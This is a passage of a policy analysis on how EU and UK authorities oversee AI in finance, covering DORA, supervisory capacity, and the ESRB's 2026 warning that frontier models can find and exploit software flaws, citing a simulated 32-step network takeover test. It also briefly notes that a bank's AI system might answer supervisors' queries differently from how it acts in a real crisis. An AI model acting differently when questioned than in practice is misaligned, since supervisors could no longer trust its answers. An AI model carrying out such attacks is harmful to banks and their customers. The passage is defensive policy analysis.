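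The Commission can now demand access to frontier models, but days before these powers took effect, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### What DORA covers

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities can designate a technology company as a critical third-party provider based on its importance to finance. Under Article 31(2), they consider how much damage a large-scale failure would do to financial services, how important the affected institutions are, how hard the company would be to replace, and how far institutions rely on it for critical functions, whether directly or through a subcontractor. A model that helps staff summarise documents would add little to the case for designation, however many banks used it.

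One of the three authorities then becomes the provider's lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate and carry out inspections. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is at most €1 million a day.

Those penalties do not apply if a provider rejects the overseer's recommendations. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make an inadequate explanation public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This threat is weakest against providers that banks cannot replace, because losing the service would cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

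The overseer also has limited powers outside the EU. It can inspect premises there only if the provider consents and the foreign authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud companies, even though the list includes some of the companies' EU subsidiaries.

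Cecchetti and colleagues dismiss DORA as a solution in a footnote, writing that it applies to critical suppliers "only in relation to their cloud computing activities" and does not contemplate the systemic risks those suppliers create. The claim about cloud computing is wrong, because DORA's Article 3(21) covers digital and data services that a company provides through technology systems on an ongoing basis. The 19 providers authorities designated in November 2025, shortly before the report appeared, include the data company Bloomberg and the telephone companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom.

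The claim about systemic risk is partly right. The first criterion in Article 31(2) of DORA is the systemic impact on financial services if a supplier has an operational failure. A model that runs without interruption but gives fifty banks the same wrong price has not failed in this sense. DORA therefore deals with outages at a shared supplier much better than with errors that reach many banks at once.

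No specialist AI developer is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported from a conference in Paris on 2 December that officials expected such companies to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) also reported that supervisors expected AI companies to qualify. The authorities have set no timetable. They would not need a new law to designate one, and DORA allows a company to request designation.

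The gap is smaller than it appears, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list and sell access to AI models through their cloud services. But a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic uses a supplier that has no EU overseer. A bank that downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers probably has no ongoing service for DORA to cover. An outage at the developer would not affect that bank, but it may still be exposed to the same model errors as every other bank that downloaded the model.

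To designate critical technology suppliers, the authorities rely on the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires institutions to keep. According to the ESRB's note, some institutions are exempt from keeping a register, and the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including the makers of open-source components. If a bank buys customer-service software from a company that rents a model from an AI developer, for example, the developer may not appear in the bank's register. Legislators could require suppliers to disclose the models inside their products, which would help the authorities count indirect users before an outage.

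The United Kingdom gives its regulators stronger powers over critical suppliers than DORA gives EU overseers, who can only recommend changes. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes a regime in which the Treasury designates suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions, and regulators can then write binding rules for them and give them directions. British and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

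### The case for leaving the law alone

Many European policymakers doubt that finance needs more AI rules. In 2025 the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. That November, the European Parliament asked for guidance on how existing rules apply and warned against overlapping ones. At a conference summarised in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025), an official argued that assessments of AI's risks should be guided by whether the financial sector can continue to fund the real economy.

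Their concern about overlap is reasonable. A bank that rents a model to score mortgage applicants must already follow banking law on credit risk and DORA on its supplier, and from December 2027 it must also follow the AI Act on the scoring system. Each regime adds paperwork, which burdens small banks most. Delay can also make finance less safe if it keeps better fraud detection out of use. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that regulating too early can hold back innovation, and they recommend phasing rules in.

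This argument is strongest against new rules on outages, since the authorities have not yet used their power under DORA to designate a specialist AI developer. It is less convincing on shared errors, because three sets of rules can apply to the same mortgage model without any of them requiring an authority to check whether fifty banks using it would make the same mistake.

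## The case for stronger authorities, and the 2026 warning on AI cyberattacks

A rule against careless uses of AI achieves little if supervisors cannot tell when a bank has broken it. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that supervisors risk losing that ability. They write that a supervisor who examines modern learning systems with conventional tools "will be blind to emerging risks". They see the authorities as in an arms race with private finance, and expect more frequent and more severe crises if the authorities fall behind.

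### What the advisers want supervisors to have

Supervisors struggle to hire AI specialists because they have tight budgets and compete with large banks, hedge funds and technology companies. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore want EU authorities to pool their resources. One shared team could test a model that banks use in all 27 member states, so that national teams would not each repeat the work.

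They also want supervisors to develop their own AI infrastructure. Authorities that rely on commercial tools may also come to rely on the industry's assurances, as they did before 2008, when banks understood their complex derivatives far better than supervisors did. Training a leading model from scratch would cost too much for most authorities. It would be cheaper to run a freely available model on their own computers and adapt it with supervisory data, though that model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones.

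Cecchetti and colleagues suggest putting financial-stability departments in charge of AI, so that authorities don't treat it as just an IT matter. IT staff can check that a model runs securely, but somebody also has to assess what happens if many banks use the same one. That assessment requires data on debts and connections across the whole financial system, and authorities would have to share this data more freely than they do now.

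Better tools would also make penalties more credible. Suppose a bank can save €10 million by skipping the tests on a new model, and the fine for doing so is €50 million. If supervisors catch one such bank in ten, the expected fine is €5 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. If they catch three in ten, the expected fine rises to €15 million, which is more than the bank saves. The report cites 2022 work by Berger and colleagues, who found that enforcement actions reduced the systemic risk that banks posed afterwards.

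Supervisors who use AI face some of the same dangers as banks. AI could let them run many more stress tests, but they may trust its answers too much, and Cecchetti and colleagues want firm internal controls. A supervisor who checks a bank's model with a near-identical one may also miss the same errors.

### Daníelsson and Uthemann's proposals

Several of these ideas draw on work by Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they describe a crisis as a moment when each institution must choose whether to run or stay. Staying is profitable if the others stay, but if they run, whoever runs last loses most. AI systems can gather information and anticipate one another's choices quickly. A shock may pass with little damage if these systems settle on staying, but if they settle on running,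 a crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours, before officials have agreed on a response.

Daníelsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private institutions. A supervisor could then ask each bank's system how the bank would respond to a 10% fall in bond prices. Suppose twenty banks each answer that they would sell €1 billion of bonds. The supervisor estimates that sales of €20 billion would push the fall to 13% and asks again. Each bank now answers that it would sell €2 billion. The supervisor can then see a spiral that no single bank's answers would reveal. This method could detect the shared errors that capital rules and DORA largely miss. Daníelsson and Uthemann also propose central bank lending that starts automatically when preset conditions are met.

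The method depends on honest and stable answers. A bank might not want to reveal its trading strategy, and its system might act differently in a real panic. Daníelsson and Uthemann are themselves cautious about letting AI manage a crisis. In another 2024 paper, on the use of AI by financial regulators, they point out that crises are rare and differ from one another, so AI has few examples to learn from. The authorities' aims may also be unclear until a crisis begins. AI is therefore better suited to routine supervision than to deciding which bank to rescue.

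### Do supervisors need to keep up?

In a footnote, Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge the objection that authorities never matched the technology of high-frequency traders, and no apparent systemic harm followed. After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, long after prices had recovered. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that AI will be different because its adoption is much more pervasive.

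They offer no evidence for this reply, but it is plausible. High-frequency traders mostly work on exchanges, which record every order and can halt trading. No exchange records how banks' models approve loans or how customers' agents move deposits. Still, the objection weakens the arms-race comparison, because a supervisor can test a trading system in advance or demand good records from its owner without being as fast as the system.

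EU supervisors already have AI tools, mostly for reading documents. The ECB's banking supervisors use Athena to search and compare documents, and Heimdall to process questionnaires about banks' prospective managers. The Bank of Italy has applied AI to the reports that institutions must file. According to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*, ECB researchers tested several methods of identifying risks on every issue of the bank's *Financial Stability Review* from 2004 to 2025, and GPT-based models were more precise than older methods that count words from a list.

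These tools can save staff a lot of time, but analysing the ECB's own publications is very different from testing a bank's trading agent. Cecchetti and colleagues do not estimate how many specialists the authorities have or how many more they need. The Commission's 36-person AI evaluation unit gives some idea of the scale, although it does not supervise banks.

### Why the ESRB issued its warning

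The General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). That spring, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Both companies restricted access to the models. The ESRB notes that developers had trained such models mainly to write good code, so it expects other companies to produce similar ones soon.

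The ESRB's main concern is that AI leaves less time to deal with software flaws before attackers exploit them. Security researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Once a flaw was known, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn it into a working attack, and the ESRB says that AI can now do this in minutes or hours. The fix itself can help attackers, because it shows which part of the software was weak.

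Suppose a bank needs ten days to test and install a fix for a software flaw. If attackers need three weeks to exploit it, the bank finishes with eleven days to spare, but if they need only six hours, it is exposed for more than nine days. The bank could install the fix sooner by skipping the tests, but a bad update can also cause an outage. The ESRB cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. AI may also uncover so many serious flaws at once that banks can no longer assess each one individually.

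The ESRB thinks frontier AI weakens the financial sector in four areas. The first is time, and the second is defenders' ability to test their systems and to detect and stop attacks. The third is concentration, since institutions depend on the same few AI providers, cloud companies and pieces of software. The fourth is the authorities' need to keep their expectations, stress tests and emergency plans up to date with the models.

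The ESRB also describes three asymmetries. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and Mistral is the only prominent one based in the EU. Attackers gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, because AI makes complex attacks cheaper while banks must keep their services running, follow rules on changing their systems and wait for suppliers to fix old software. Large institutions can afford better protection than small ones. A security team that costs €5 million a year takes 0.1% of a bank's income if the bank earns €5 billion, but 5% if it earns €100 million.

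A cyberattack becomes a systemic problem when it stops a service that everyone needs or makes people doubt institutions that were not attacked. The ESRB's note describes three hypothetical scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals attack smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Most of the banks cope, but customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones because they fear their own bank will be next. In another, foreign intelligence services spend years inside the systems of large banks and central banks. In the most severe, a hostile state disrupts payment and settlement systems, spreads false information and leaks its AI model so that others can join the attack.

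### The British test

The ESRB's numerical evidence on AI's abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's simulation, "The Last Ones", divides an attack on a company's network into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete them. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, or about eleven. With the same computing budget, the latest models could complete all 32.

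That is very fast progress for about half a year, but the ESRB compares the older models' average result with the newer models' best, and doesn't say how often the newer models succeeded. The test also covers only one simulated company. The ESRB's description mentions no defenders, whereas a real bank has staff and software that watch for intruders. The result is good evidence that AI can now carry out a long attack without human help, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-defended bank.

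### What the ESRB wants, and who controls access

In its non-binding warning, the ESRB wants supervisors to give AI-driven cyber risk appropriate priority and to ensure that banks' boards commit to reducing it, with clear responsibilities, planned responses and the money to carry them out. It considers protecting payment and settlement systems essential. It also wants the authorities to coordinate with one another and with AI companies, software makers, security firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The EU already has a framework for sharing information among financial authorities during a major cyber incident.

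The ESRB also calls for measures to give the EU and its member states access to new frontier models, so that defenders can find flaws before attackers do. It opposes access deals limited to selected countries or types of institution, which could split the single market. But the EU does not control the supply of these models, and Anthropic and OpenAI first gave access mainly to US institutions. They later extended it to some in the EU, though not in every member state.

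In June 2026, a US export-control directive covered two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended access to them for all customers. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Lagarde called the episode a clear reminder of Europe's vulnerability. By October, according to The Brussels Times, Anthropic had restored access to one model, intended for general use, after some weeks. The other was open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

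European law offers little help. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but this does not give European banks the right to use the model on their own software. The ESRB compares the restrictions with existing controls on advanced computer chips and thinks they could spread. It therefore calls for European capacity and "strategic autonomy", although building a competitive European model would take years and a great deal of money.

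### From the warning to the action plans

The ECB can demand more of banks than the ESRB can. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB published a letter to the heads of the large banks it supervises. The letter required them to assess the new threats without delay and to submit an action plan by 31 October that sets out resources, responsibilities and deadlines, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. Supervisory teams will discuss the plans with each bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare the plans, which should reveal weaknesses that many banks share, and will share its conclusions with the banks.

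To make room for collecting the plans, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The three European Supervisory Authorities backed the ESRB's warning and are working with national supervisors to clarify what they expect of other financial firms.

Lagarde made the wider argument in a speech on 1 October, published as the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026). She grouped the dangers under financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics, and argued that policymakers must anticipate risks to the whole system, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*. The risks can compound one another. For example, if a government cuts off access to a model, European banks may lose a defence against attackers who still have a similar model.

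She also gave a reason to put cyberattacks ahead of synchronised trading: only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey had given AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades, whereas every bank runs software that attackers can target. In November she called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026).

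An ECB study published that month, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), supports the view that attackers may benefit more. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while the cost of protection rises, and even well-protected banks are at risk from unequal access to models and from their outside suppliers.

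Past incidents are a reason not to give up testing fixes for the sake of speed. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks, and about one in five cyber incidents began at an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Rushed fixes could add to the accidents that already cause most major incidents. The figures may be a poor guide, however, to attacks using AI models that hardly existed when the incidents happened.

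By December, impatience with the official response was growing. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The action plans leave a gap on patching, because a bank can't install a fix that its supplier has not written. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not apply in full until December 2027.

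### Did the ESRB change its mind?

In December 2025, the ESRB's advisers judged existing policy tools "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient. Six months later, the General Board found "no fully effective mitigation framework" for the cyber risk from frontier AI. The two statements seem to contradict each other.

Most of the apparent conflict between the two statements comes from their difference in scope. Cecchetti and colleagues were writing about the whole financial system, and mainly about capital, liquidity and market rules. They made an exception for cyberattacks, which they thought might require fundamental changes. The Board was writing only about cyberattacks. The tools also serve different purposes, since capital can cover the losses from an attack but can't restart a payment system.

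The Board also set a high standard, since hardly any safeguard in finance is "fully effective". Deposit insurance, for example, has not ended bank runs. More specifically, the accompanying note says that no single framework appears sufficient if attacks strike many institutions at once or hit something they all depend on. A bank's usual defences may still handle a more limited attack.

New evidence explains the change in urgency. Cecchetti and colleagues stated that they were extrapolating from developments up to autumn 2025 and that later advances might call for an entirely new approach. They could not have known how the 2026 models would perform on the British test. The General Board changed its own rating between March and June, and a difference in subject cannot explain that change.

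This evidence strengthens the advisers' case for giving supervisors their own AI infrastructure, which could have seemed an expensive preference in 2025. A European supervisor that had come to rely on either of the suspended models would have lost access to it in June 2026, as the banks did. The evidence doesn't bear directly on whether the advisers were right about capital and liquidity, because a model's ability to break into a network doesn't help regulators decide how much capital a bank needs against a bad credit model.
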